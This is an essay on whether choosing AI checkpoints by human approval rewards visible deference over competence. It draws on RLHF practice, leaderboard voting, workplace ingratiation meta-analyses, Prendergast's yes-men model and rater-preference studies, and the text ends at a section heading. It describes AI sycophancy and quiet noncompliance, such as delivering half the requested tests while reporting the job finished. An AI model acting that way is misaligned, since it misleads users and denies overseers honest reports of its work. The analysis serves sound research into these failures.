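# Does selecting AI systems on evaluator approval favor visible deference over competence?

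## What the question asks and where people choose between models

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use human approval to decide how a model should behave and which version to release. Approval is a person's favorable judgment of an answer or a model, such as a rating, a vote, a thumbs-up or a preference between two answers. It is easy to collect, and it covers requests that have no answer key. But research on performance appraisal finds that supervisors give somewhat higher ratings to employees who practice ingratiation, which is behavior intended to make the supervisor like them, such as flattery, favors and agreement with the supervisor's opinions. If the people who judge AI models react the same way, a developer who keeps the best-liked model may be keeping the most deferential one, which may not do the best work.

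In a hypothetical case, a developer is choosing between two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. A rater pastes in a program that prints wrong delivery dates and writes that the fault must lie in the date parser. Checkpoint A praises the diagnosis, promises to make everything work and returns a rewritten parser. Checkpoint B answers that the parser is fine but the program ignores time zones, and returns a two-line fix. On 100 similar tasks with known answers, A solves 60 and B solves 68, but the rater sees only the two replies, and A's reply agrees with them. The developer's choice depends on how much weight the rater's preference gets relative to the results on the 100 tasks.

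B has more competence, which is how well a system does the task by a standard independent of what the evaluator likes, such as correctness or a later outcome. A shows more visible deference, which is behavior an evaluator can see that signals agreement, obedience or respect, whether or not the work matches it. These are separate scales, so a third checkpoint could be high on both by thanking the rater warmly and fixing the time zones.

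Sycophancy is narrower than deference. It means agreeing with or praising a user when the facts or the user's interests call for correction, though researchers define its limits differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, count only agreement with a false belief that the user's message conveys. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way of training a model on approval.) *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) uses a broader test with three conditions: the user expresses a belief, preference or self-image, the model moves toward it, and in doing so the model gives up independent judgment or omits a correction that was due. The test does not require a factual error, and it excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement.

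The arithmetic examples in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) illustrate the boundary. If a user believes that 18 − 12 = 6 and the model also answers 6, it genuinely agrees, even if it adds that the question was insightful. If the user believes the answer is 5 and the model answers 6, it disagrees correctly. But a model can also answer 5 when the user rightly believes 6, so disagreeing with users doesn't prove that a model is competent.

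Researchers use the term "sycophancy" loosely. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that one pair of researchers changed it to "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) raises the further problem that a single sycophancy score does not distinguish whether a model agrees out of uncertainty, deference to authority or strategic compliance.

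Two more terms describe how a model handles work it does not do. Suppose the rater also asked for a test of every function, and the model can write only half of them. If it tells the rater this, it is making an open objection, which means saying that an instruction is mistaken, or that it will not or could not be carried out. If it hands over half the tests and describes the job as finished, that is quiet noncompliance, which means appearing to carry out an instruction while not doing so, or not mentioning that part of it was not done. Quiet noncompliance does not have to be intentional. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, calls for open objection. It says that a model that cannot fulfill an instruction should be explicit about it, and that deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding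 counts as a lie of omission.

### Beliefs, instructions and oversight

People often use "deferential" for three different things: agreeing with a user's beliefs, obeying instructions, and accepting human oversight, which means letting people correct, stop or retrain the system. The Model Spec has separate rules for each.

On beliefs, OpenAI's Model Spec says that the facts in an answer should not change with the user's stance. For example, if a user shares a haiku with the wrong syllable count, a good reply expresses enjoyment of the poem and mentions the count. On instructions, OpenAI's rules outrank those of a developer building a product, and the developer's outrank the user's. If a developer tells a tutoring app to give only hints, the app should therefore keep giving hints even when a pupil demands the full solution. On oversight, the model may not adopt self-preservation or evading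 shutdown as a goal.

The rules also differ in strength. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the defaults, which users can adjust, so a user who wants flattery can ask for it. It does not let users or developers override the rule against undermining the chain of command, so neither can ask for a model that resists being switched off.

A model can be sycophantic, obedient, or accepting of oversight in any combination. It might tell the user that the parser is fine, rewrite it anyway because the user insists, and stop at once when told to. This is close to what the Model Spec recommends, which is that a model act like a conscientious employee who pushes back politely and respects the final decision. Another model might agree with every opinion the user states but skip half the instructions. So we can't infer how obedient a model is from how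 sycophantic it is, or infer how it behaves under oversight from either.

Deference is also sometimes the right behavior, most obviously when the user is right. Most studies that challenge a model's answers count the correct answers it abandons. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) also counts the wrong answers it fixes, and finds that a challenge can lead a model to correct itself when it has room to reason. The paper also cites work in which reducing sycophancy inside a model suppressed its agreement with users who were right. Helpful and harmful deference may have a common cause. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), models that defer more to the user also update more on other sources in the conversation, and the two behaviors rely on overlapping weights. On that reading, factual sycophancy is the ordinary use of context with too much weight given to the user's opinion.

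*Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) mostly warns about agreeable tutors, but it acknowledges that a tutor may have good reason to follow an instructor's notation and that blunt correction can make some learners give up. Rewarding deference is therefore not always a mistake. It is a bias only when raters reward deference more than its value to the user justifies.

### Where approval enters

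RLHF usually starts with comparisons between answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes the whole process over 15 generations of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators see a description of the character, the conversation so far and typically two candidate replies, and rank the replies by how engaging they are. The developers filter out pairs that differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model does not just learn to write longer replies with more emojis.

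These rankings train a reward model, a model that predicts how much people will approve of an answer. The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for sports rankings. It gives each answer, or each competing model, one score. If A's score exceeds B's by a gap d, the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

With no gap, A wins half the time. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. The fitted scores are the ones that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only gaps matter, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. The formula also predicts results for pairs that raters never compared. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, A should beat C about 88% of the time.

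The score does not show why a reply won. Suppose, for illustration, that a correct fix adds 1.0 to a reply's score with a certain group of raters and endorsing their diagnosis adds 1.2. A reply that endorses a wrong diagnosis scores 0.2 higher than one that corrects it, and wins 55% of comparisons between them. A reward model fitted to those choices will reward correctness, but will reward agreement slightly more.

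In best-of-N, a reward model replaces the human rater. A system produces N answers to the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. The score depends only on the conversation and the text of each answer. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used N = 4 while training models for Meta's assistant, and updated the model on the winning answers. One of their reward models predicted whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction (a heart emoji), which about 0.1% of messages receive. Best-of-N itself selects between answers, but training on the winners also changes the model, making it more likely to repeat whatever won them approval.

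Model selection in the strict sense means choosing one of several finished candidates without changing its weights. Nie and colleagues put intermediate checkpoints and candidate versions through the same evaluation and deploy the best one next. They use win rates from reward models, and before the public launch people also compared successive versions side by side.

There may be many checkpoints to choose from, and the measure used can change which one is kept. *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024) compared 15, one from after each pass through the training data, with a language model as judge instead of a person. The eleventh had the highest win rate. The second had the lowest prediction error, but it scored 16.5% on a public preference test, against 29.77% for the eleventh. Both figures are preference scores, so they do not show that the eleventh checkpoint was right more often.

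Smaller teams sometimes choose a checkpoint by hand. The developers of a Tamil language model, described in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), fixed their selection rule in advance, with thresholds for translation, tool use and a set of probes. No checkpoint passed. A run of late checkpoints failed only one identity item, each by accepting a user's false claim about what the model had said earlier. The team waived that item and picked a finalist, and the first author later chose the release checkpoint. The paper discloses all of this. One test item is weak evidence of a model's general behavior, but in this case the team weighed a sycophantic answer against other qualities and accepted it.

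Before a release, larger companies run A/B tests, in which they give different users different versions of a product and compare the combined results. The judges are ordinary users, and each normally sees only one version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, lists the measures the company looks at: thumbs up and down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage. OpenAI runs these tests after automated evaluations, safety checks and "vibe checks" by in-house experts.

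Few candidates reach this stage. Nie and colleagues compared each new model with a baseline for seven days. Han and colleagues tested three models that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions (0, 0.1 and 0.3), on at least a million prompts each. They also found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and real Love rates across ten earlier models. They proposed using the prediction, alongside checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety, to block releases that would lower the real rate, so predicted approval could rule out a candidate before any user tries it.

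Public leaderboards compare the most models. On Arena, earlier called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry scores. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported over three million votes across more than 400 public models and more than 300 pre-release tests. Arena's policy in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* allows a developer to enter several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, normally after each has received at least 1,000 votes.

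Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4. They say that choosing among several final candidates is very common, and that a clear lead on such a leaderboard can sway the choice. They object that only a few companies used private testing. Arena replied that any developer may submit as many variants as the site has capacity for. Both sides accept that developers submit sets of near-finished models to public voters, and that the votes can influence which one they release. This matters more for the question of deference than the dispute over fairness does.

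### Four links that can each fail

The hypothesis that selection on approval favors visible deference over competence, and hides failures as it does so, is a chain of four claims.

1. Raters reward deference beyond its worth. This fails if people like agreeable answers mainly because those answers are also correct or clear, or if flattery puts them off.

2. Candidates differ in deference. If every checkpoint from a training run flatters users equally, a biased rater has nothing to choose between, and selection leaves deference where it was.

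3. Selection carries the raters' bias into the chosen model. Correctness tests or safety checks may decide the matter first, or the best-liked candidate may also be the most competent. The choice may also be largely noise. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), which dealt with models trained on mathematics, it remained unresolved whether picking the apparently best checkpoint beat simply keeping the last one. That was selection on mathematical performance, and approval may be no easier to measure.

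4. The pressure raises quiet noncompliance. A rater who sees only the reply cannot tell finished work from a convincing description of it, so a model that promises and skips can earn as much approval as one that promises and delivers, and more than one that objects. But a model can flatter its users and still do everything they ask. This claim could be false even if approval reliably selects for deference, and it needs evidence about what models actually did, set against what they reported.

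## What supervisors reward in employees, and what employees hide

The idea that approval favors deference comes from research on employees, where the evidence is plentiful but uneven. In the meta-analysis *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, Gordon (1996) found that ingratiation, such as flattery, had a small positive effect on performance evaluations and a significantly stronger one on liking. Both effects varied with the tactic, how transparent it was, and whether the person judging was its target or an observer.

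### How much ingratiation raises ratings

Later meta-analyses express the effect as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 0, knowing who flatters the boss most is no help in guessing who gets the best ratings. At 1, the two rankings are identical. For values in between it helps to think of pairs. If ingratiation and ratings both follow bell curves and we draw two employees at random, the more ingratiating one has the higher rating with probability

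1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the correlation. A correlation of 0.25 gives 58%, and one of 0.50 gives 67%.

Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003), in *Influence tactics and work outcomes*, found a correlation of 0.35 between ingratiation and assessments of performance. The correlation was 0.26 for supervisors' assessments and 0.60 for interviewers'. Reasoned argument, which means backing a request with facts and logic, had a stronger correlation than ingratiation, at 0.50, though only four studies had measured it. Assertiveness, such as making demands, had a correlation of −0.19. Self-promotion correlated negatively with supervisors' assessments (−0.25) but positively with interviewers' (+0.58).

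Peck and Levashina (2017), in *Impression Management and Interview and Job Performance Ratings*, sorted tactics into two groups. Self-focused tactics, such as self-promotion, advertise the employee's own competence. Other-focused tactics work on the supervisor. They are mostly ingratiation, though the category also takes in bargaining and appeals to higher authority. The two meta-analyses agree about other-focused behavior on the job and disagree about nearly everything else:

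| Tactic | Meta-analysis | Job ratings | Interview ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation | 2003 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| Other-focused tactics | 2017 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Self-promotion | 2003 | −0.25 | 0.58 |
| Self-focused tactics | 2017 | 0.18 (not significant) | 0.24 |

There are good arguments for expecting impression management to matter more in interviews and for expecting it to matter more on the job. An interviewer has only an hour and a résumé, so charm should count for more than it does with a supervisor who has watched the person work for a year. Barrick, Shaffer and DeGrassi found that pattern in 2009. Impression management as a whole correlated 0.47 with interview ratings and 0.15 with job ratings. Peck and Levashina expected the opposite for other-focused tactics. They reasoned that people boast to strangers but are more modest with those who know them, which makes ingratiation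 the more fitting tactic on the job.

Their data are too thin to settle the question. They searched nine journals for the phrase "impression management" and ended up with 18 articles. The figure for other-focused tactics and job ratings rests on four samples totaling 4,113 people, about 3,700 of whom come from one sample. In the three smaller samples, the person giving the rating was also the target of the tactics, and the correlation was 0.15 before statistical correction and 0.28 after.

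That correction needs explaining, because it accounts for a good part of these numbers. Ratings are noisy, and noise weakens any correlation. Meta-analysts estimate what the correlation would have been without it:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of the tactic measure × reliability of the rating)

Reliability here is how well two measurements of the same thing agree, for example two supervisors' ratings of one employee. Suppose the observed correlation in a study is 0.20, and the reliability is 0.80 for its ingratiation questionnaire and 0.52 for its ratings. The corrected correlation is 0.20 / √(0.80 × 0.52), or 0.31.

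Higgins and colleagues used an interrater reliability of 0.52 for ratings. *An updated meta analysis of the interrater reliability* (2024) gives higher values, 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for others, and recommends against applying one average to every job. Using 0.68 lowers the corrected value in the example to 0.27 and would lower the 2003 figure for supervisors from 0.26 to about 0.23. Peck and Levashina corrected for the consistency between items on a questionnaire, which does not capture disagreement between supervisors. Corrected figures from different meta-analyses are therefore only roughly comparable.

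The results also vary across studies by more than chance would produce. Peck and Levashina estimated that in 80% of settings the true correlation lies between −0.03 and 0.37 for other-focused tactics in interviews, and between −0.17 and 0.52 for self-focused tactics in job ratings. An employer who knows only the average cannot tell whether ingratiation helps in a particular office, or how much it matters there.

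Some of the variation may depend on who does the rating. In interviews, impression management of all kinds correlated 0.27 with ratings by the person it was aimed at, and 0.11 with ratings by an observer, which was not distinguishable from zero. Peck and Levashina had argued beforehand that either rater might be easier to influence. An interviewer who asks questions, keeps up the conversation and scores the answers might have too little attention left to separate charm from content, or active listening might make the interviewer harder to fool than a passive observer. The results favor the first argument, but only weakly, because the confidence intervals overlap (0.19 to 0.35 for targets, −0.06 to 0.29 for observers). For other-focused tactics alone, the correlations were 0.21 for targets and 0.09 for observers, and the observers' correlation was small but reliably above zero. The comparison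 applies only to interviews, because there were no observer samples for job ratings.

### Bias or better work

Wayne and colleagues proposed in 1997 that other-focused tactics raise a subordinate's rating indirectly, by making the supervisor like the subordinate and see the two of them as similar. Gordon's results fit this account, because an effect that has to pass through liking should be weaker on ratings than on liking itself. If ingratiation correlated 0.5 with liking and liking correlated 0.5 with ratings, and no other path existed, ingratiation would correlate only 0.25 with ratings.

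A correlation can also arise without any such path, because conscientious employees may both praise their boss and do good work. Bolino, Klotz and Daniels (2014) ruled this out in *The Impact of Impression Management Over Time* by keeping the employee's performance the same for every supervisor. They asked 86 business students to supervise a new subordinate, actually the experimenters' accomplice, as he entered transactions on an accounting worksheet in five two-minute trials. Depending on the condition, he flattered the supervisor, promoted himself, apologized, justified his mistakes, or did none of these.

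The students liked the ingratiating subordinate more throughout. They also rated his performance higher than in the control condition, and this advantage grew over the session, although the researchers had predicted that it would fade. Self-promotion also raised liking and ratings. The study is the most direct evidence here that ingratiation can raise a rating when the work is the same. But it was small, with only 34 people in the comparison between ingratiation and control, and the students had nothing at stake. The paper also reports significant effects on performance ratings in its results section, but according to its discussion of limitations, none of them was significant.

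Bolino and colleagues then followed new waitstaff at two restaurants. Two weeks after hiring, ingratiation correlated 0.34 with how much supervisors liked the employee but only 0.03 with performance ratings. Eight weeks later, both correlations were close to zero. Only 20 employees and their supervisors completed the second round, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. Still, these supervisors seem to have liked some employees without rating them higher.

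Even when ingratiation does raise ratings, the higher ratings may be deserved. *Ingratiating with bosses for favourable performance ratings* (2023) covers 180 customer service teams in Pakistan's hospitality industry. Psychological safety, the shared sense that team members can speak up or admit errors without being punished, and how much members helped each other together statistically accounted for the whole link between ingratiation and ratings. If friendliness toward the boss makes a team easier to work in, and its members then help each other more, a higher rating rewards something real. But a questionnaire study cannot establish that order of events, and higher ratings might instead improve a team's mood. Guests' experience of the service would be a better test of whether the ratings are deserved than another judgment from inside the company.

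Supervisors also notice when employees are trying to win their favor. Wang, Liden and Liu (2025), in *The Curvilinear Effect of Newcomer Ingratiation on Leader–Member Exchange*, found that newly hired employees' working relationships with their supervisors improved with more ingratiation up to a point and then worsened. They explain that supervisors take friendly behavior as a wish to build a relationship but also suspect selfish motives. In their account, the first impression strengthens steadily as the behavior increases, while suspicion grows slowly at first and then faster once the behavior becomes blatant.

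Wang and colleagues measured ingratiation as supervisors perceived it, and they note that earlier studies found only a low correlation between those perceptions and employees' own accounts. This matters for detecting ingratiation, because the flattery supervisors recognize may be the kind that works least well. Skill also seems to affect how well it works. In the interview studies that Peck and Levashina pooled, impression management correlated 0.36 with ratings for people already in the labor market and 0.15 for students, though the two groups used it about equally often.

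The best way to tell whether high ratings reflect bias or better work is to compare them with results. *Self‐monitoring and job performance*, by Moser, Ebner and colleagues, does this for self-monitoring, the habit of adjusting one's behavior to the company one is in. The habit makes ingratiation easier but is distinct from it. Across 35 samples, self-monitoring correlated 0.12 with job performance, but the relationship appeared only in supervisors' ratings, not in measures of outcomes. Within those ratings, it appeared only for contextual performance, such as cooperation and helpfulness, and not for the core task. Moser and colleagues conclude that self-monitors mostly succeed in shaping impressions, but they call the differences between types of measure modest. Cooperation is also hard to capture in output figures, so self-monitors could be better colleagues even if their measured output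 is no higher.

Self-monitoring looks better in *Do chameleons lead better?*, where Pinto, Lei and Wang combined 55 samples totaling 9,029 people and found that self-monitors were more likely to emerge as leaders and were also more effective ones. This is evidence that bias alone doesn't explain their rise, to the extent that effectiveness was measured independently of the leader's charm. If colleagues rated effectiveness, the same good impression could have raised both those ratings and the self-monitors' chances of becoming leaders.

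In general, ratings follow output only loosely. In *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (1995), Bommer and colleagues put the corrected correlation between ratings and output at about 0.39. By the formula above, the employee with the higher output also gets the better rating in about 63% of pairs. Ingratiation can't explain all of the remaining disagreement, since a sales figure depends on the territory as well as the salesperson. But the correlation is low enough that things other than output could have a large influence on who gets ahead.

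### Prendergast's theory of yes men

Everything so far assumes that supervisors enjoy agreement. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) showed that an incentive to agree can arise even if they don't, from the ordinary need to motivate employees. The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the basic model in plain terms, and a numerical version shows how it works.

A boss needs to know how many weeks a project will take. An employee can investigate and make an estimate, which is more accurate the harder they work. The boss has a rougher estimate. Nobody will learn the true answer in time to base the employee's pay on it, so the boss can only compare the two estimates and pay more the closer they are.

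At first this works well. An employee who has no idea what the boss thinks earns the most by investigating carefully and reporting the result honestly, because the boss's estimate is probably close to the truth.

The problem arises when the employee picks up a hint about the boss's view. Suppose the employee's investigation points to 10 weeks, but a remark suggests that the boss's estimate is 16. We measure accuracy by error variance, the average squared error, and set it at 1 for the investigation, 4 for the boss's estimate and 1 for the hint as a guide to what the boss thinks. We assume that the errors are independent and that there is no other information. The employee could now give either of two answers.

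- The best estimate of the project's length gives the hint a weight of 1 / (1 + 4 + 1), or one sixth, because the boss is poorly informed. It comes to 11 weeks.
- The best prediction of the boss's opinion gives the hint a weight of (1 + 4) / (1 + 4 + 1), or five sixths. It comes to 15 weeks.

An employee whose pay depends on matching the boss will say 15. This is true even if the employee neither likes nor fears the boss, and even if the boss wants the truth.

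The boss can't easily undo the distortion. Someone who knew which hint the employee had heard could work backward from 15 to 10. A boss who knows only their own opinion has to guess the hint from it, so their estimate of the employee's finding has an error variance of 26 instead of 1.

The hint also removes most of the reason to work. Suppose pay falls with the squared gap between the report and the boss's estimate. Without a hint, an employee who cuts their own error variance from 3 to 1 reduces the expected squared gap from 7 to 5. With the hint, the same effort reduces it from 0.875 to 0.833, a reduction about a fiftieth as large. Finding out what the boss thinks raises pay far more but gives the boss no new information.

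A flat salary removes the incentive to distort the report, but it also removes the incentive to investigate. Prendergast concludes that a firm may do best to avoid performance pay in order to keep its workers honest. He also expects firms to centralize decisions more than they would if workers had no wish to conform.

Overcoming Bias points out that, under the model, a boss in this position should hide their opinion for as long as possible, yet real bosses surrounded by yes men usually announce it. The post suggests that they may be displaying dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. Either explanation adds a motive that the original model did not include.

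Economists have also disputed whether the conflict between effort and honesty is unavoidable. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showed that a well-designed contract can get both. In the numerical example, the firm could ask for the finding and the hint separately, combine them itself with weights of one sixth and five sixths, and pay by how close the result comes to the boss's view. The employee would then lose nothing by reporting the true finding. So yes men are a product of a bad reward scheme, one that judges every answer by its resemblance to the boss's opinion.

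Monitoring supervisors more closely may not help. Prendergast and Topel (1993), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, argue that directly monitoring supervisors' decisions creates yes men, and that firms therefore tie pay less closely to performance and allocate rewards by bureaucratic rules. Those rules are inefficient in individual cases, but they are harder for a supervisor's favorites to get around.

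Employees can even be under pressure to disagree. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, consider people who alone know how good their information is. Such a person may disobey an instruction so that others will think they are able. Kim and Ryu's yes-men also have a good reason to conform, because the instruction contains information. Disagreement is therefore no more reliable a sign of competence in employees than in models.

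### What employees keep to themselves

Part of the hypothesis about AI is also that pressure to please produces work that looks compliant but isn't. Research on organizations has examined several related ideas, but most of it concerns what employees don't say rather than instructions they don't carry out.

Morrison and Milliken (2000), in *Organizational Silence*, described how a whole workforce can come to withhold concerns about problems. In their account, managers who dislike negative feedback and assume that employees are self-interested build routines that discourage speaking up. The paper explains how silence might spread but does not measure how common it is. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) then interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. A common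 reason was the fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer.

The interviews show that employees withhold objections, but not that they leave work undone. An employee can keep quiet about a bad plan and still carry it out completely.

Hewlin studied facades of conformity, in which people pretend to share their organization's values. Her later survey asked employees how much they did this themselves. An employee might, for example, praise the company's devotion to its customers at every meeting while privately finding it absurd. This insincere agreement is close to what we would call sycophancy in a model, and it too is compatible with doing every task properly.

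Meyer and Rowan (1977) come closest to describing noncompliance in *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that organizations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, then keep those structures separate from daily work, which they called decoupling. For instance, a factory might introduce an inspection procedure to satisfy its regulator and fill in every form, but run its machines as before. However, this is again a theory, and it concerns how whole organizations respond to outsiders rather than how individual employees respond to a supervisor.

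None of these works measures whether employees respond to pressure for approval with quiet noncompliance. A study that did would need an independent record of the work, such as an audit, to compare with what employees reported. It would also need to compare workplaces where pleasing the boss mattered more with those where it mattered less.

Incentives give a reason to expect some concealment. When an employee warns that a project is failing, a sensible boss may cancel it, and the employee then loses any bonus for completing it. If the firm rewards finished projects but not warnings, the employee does better by staying silent and hoping the project recovers, even when the boss isn't vain.

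Admitting mistakes may also hurt employees less than they fear. In the accounting experiment, apologies at first raised the subordinate's performance ratings, but Bolino and colleagues found that the benefit wore off with repetition. In the restaurants, a combined measure of apologies and justifications correlated 0.25 with performance ratings soon after hiring and −0.10 eight weeks later. Supervisors may forgive a new employee's admitted mistakes but lose patience with someone who keeps making them. Both samples are too small to support a firmer conclusion, and apologizing after a failure differs from telling the boss beforehand that an instruction cannot work.

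### What carries over to AI models

The reasons employees gave for their silence don't transfer directly to a language model, which has no salary, promotion prospects or reputation among colleagues to protect. But selection can favor agreeableness even if the model has no motive to please. A developer who keeps the checkpoint raters like best also keeps whatever agreeableness won them over, even if it arose by accident during training.

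Prendergast's model applies to chatbots better than might be expected. Its employee has to guess the boss's opinion from hints, whereas a person who asks a chatbot for help often states an opinion in the question. The rater in the earlier example wrote that the fault must lie in the date parser. In the model, that is a hint with zero error variance, so the best prediction of the rater's opinion is the one they stated. If the rater judges the reply by how well it fits what they already believe, investigating the program adds nothing to the score. The objection about bosses who reveal their views loses its force here, because users reveal theirs in the ordinary course of describing their problem.

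The model stops applying when the rater can check the answer. Someone who runs the program and sees the right delivery dates has information that the boss in the model never gets in time. So the analogy predicts the most harm on questions where the rater has an opinion but no way to test it, and little harm on tasks with visible results.

Research on liking is harder to apply to AI ratings, because it is not obvious which workplace situation they resemble. Raters are often strangers who see a few replies and never return, which is closer to an interview than to a yearly appraisal. However, the two main meta-analyses give very different figures for interviews, 0.60 and 0.17. Their results are more consistent for self-promotion, which helped in interviews in both. If that held for models, confident claims about the quality of their work might win over strangers as effectively as agreement does.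 That would be unwelcome, since falsely reporting that work is finished is also a kind of self-promotion. The figure of 0.50 for reasoned argument is more hopeful, because it suggests that raters may accept a correction when it comes with reasons.

The contrast between targets and observers also applies to people who rate AI replies. A user who reacts to a reply in their own conversation is the target of any agreement, while a hired annotator who compares two replies to somebody else's question is closer to the observer in an interview. We would tentatively expect more bias from the user based on the employee data, but direct measurements of how people rate AI answers are better evidence than any figure from job interviews.

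The number of raters also matters. An employee usually has one supervisor, whose moods and private tastes add noise to the rating, while a developer may combine votes from thousands of people. Averaging removes the noise in individual votes but keeps any bias the raters share, so a weak preference for agreement that hardly shows in a single vote can decide a comparison between two models. The corrected correlations, which estimate what would remain without noise, may therefore be a better guide to selection by mass voting than the smaller observed ones. However, a supervisor has time to become suspicious of an employee who praises every idea, while a voter who sees only one reply can't notice that pattern.

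The benefits that might justify ingratiation at work transfer poorly to chatbots. In the hospitality teams, friendliness toward the boss was associated with more help between colleagues, but a chatbot talking to one user has no such team. Warmth may still put a user at ease and make them more willing to explain their problem, but agreeing that the parser is at fault doesn't help with that.

The largest difference between employees and AI models is that researchers can test this question on models by direct experiment, whereas research on employees has mostly had to rely on correlations. Nobody can make two copies of an employee, have one agree with the boss and the other disagree, and erase the boss's memory in between. Bolino and colleagues had to train an accomplice even to approximate this. A developer can give a single checkpoint the same problem a thousand times, with and without the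 user's opinion attached, and count the correct answers in each case. The developer can then show different raters replies that are equally accurate and differ only in how much they agree with the user.

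## What human raters reward in AI answers

A supervisor's rating mixes liking, cooperation and results in ways that are hard to separate, but with AI answers, researchers can examine thousands of choices between two replies to the same message. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, used 15,000 such pairs from HH-RLHF, a 2022 Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful reply. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs.

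They then fitted a formula to the raters' choices. It works like the Bradley-Terry model, except that the gap between the two replies is a sum of parts:

d = α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃

Each φ is +1 if the first reply has more of a feature, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is that feature's weight in the raters' choices. The probability that a rater prefers the first reply is again 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). The formula correctly predicted the choice for 71.3% of new pairs, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

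No single feature had much effect on these raters' choices. When two replies differed on only one feature, raters preferred the one with more of it at most about 56% of the time. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, but truthfulness also helped. A 56% chance of being preferred corresponds to a weight of about 0.24, so two other features of that weight would outweigh agreement. A reply that agreed with the user but did worse on both would be preferred only about 44% of the time.

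The regression controls for truthfulness only as far as GPT-4 could judge it. It also doesn't show whether raters reward agreement as much when the user is wrong as when the user is right. Sharma and colleagues separately tested cases where the user was wrong, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a reply that agreed. The agreeing reply was a strong one, because a reward model had rated it the best of 4,096 attempts.

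Crowdworkers usually preferred the correction to a persuasive falsehood, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. This fits Prendergast's model, in which the incentive to agree is strongest when the boss can't check the answer. But the crowdworkers were judging replies to somebody else's mistake, so the experiment measured whether a falsehood could fool them. People who hold the mistaken belief themselves may be harder to correct.

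### Separating warranted from unwarranted agreement

In the Meta paper *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) judged the user's claim as well as the reply, to account for users who are right. The paper's first study is the fullest current test of what human raters prefer. The paper also examines automated judges and personalization as sources of agreement.

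The grader is a language model that works in two steps. It first labels each claim in the user's message as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, unverifiable, or religious or value-based. It then sorts the reply into one of seven types and gives it an agreeability score:

- 0: strong challenge
- 1: soft challenge
- 2: clarifying questions
- 3: neutral
- 4: omission of a relevant concern
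- 5: implicit validation
- 6: explicit validation

The score measures how strongly the reply sides with the user, whether or not the user is right. The grader also combines the two steps to flag inappropriate agreement, where the reply fails to challenge a claim that needs correction, and inappropriate pushback, where it strongly challenges a valid claim.

A reply can validate a claim without endorsing it outright. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism. A reply that mentions various theories and calls the issue complex and still debated counts as implicit validation because it treats a settled question as open.

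Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the grader matched the majority of three human annotators on 92% of 299 replies, and the agreed judgment of five experts on 93% of another 99.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues used three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose between replies as if they had written the requests themselves. In Chatbot Arena, a public voting site that has since been renamed, users judged replies to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose the best of four replies. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. They split each four-way choice into pairs to make the datasets comparable.

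| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred reply less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The margin is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable. It is positive in all three datasets, but ties are the most common outcome in each. Excluding ties, the more agreeable reply was preferred about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The first two figures are close to the 56% maximum that Sharma and colleagues found for a single feature, but the newer analysis does not adjust for the replies' other qualities.

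### When the user is wrong

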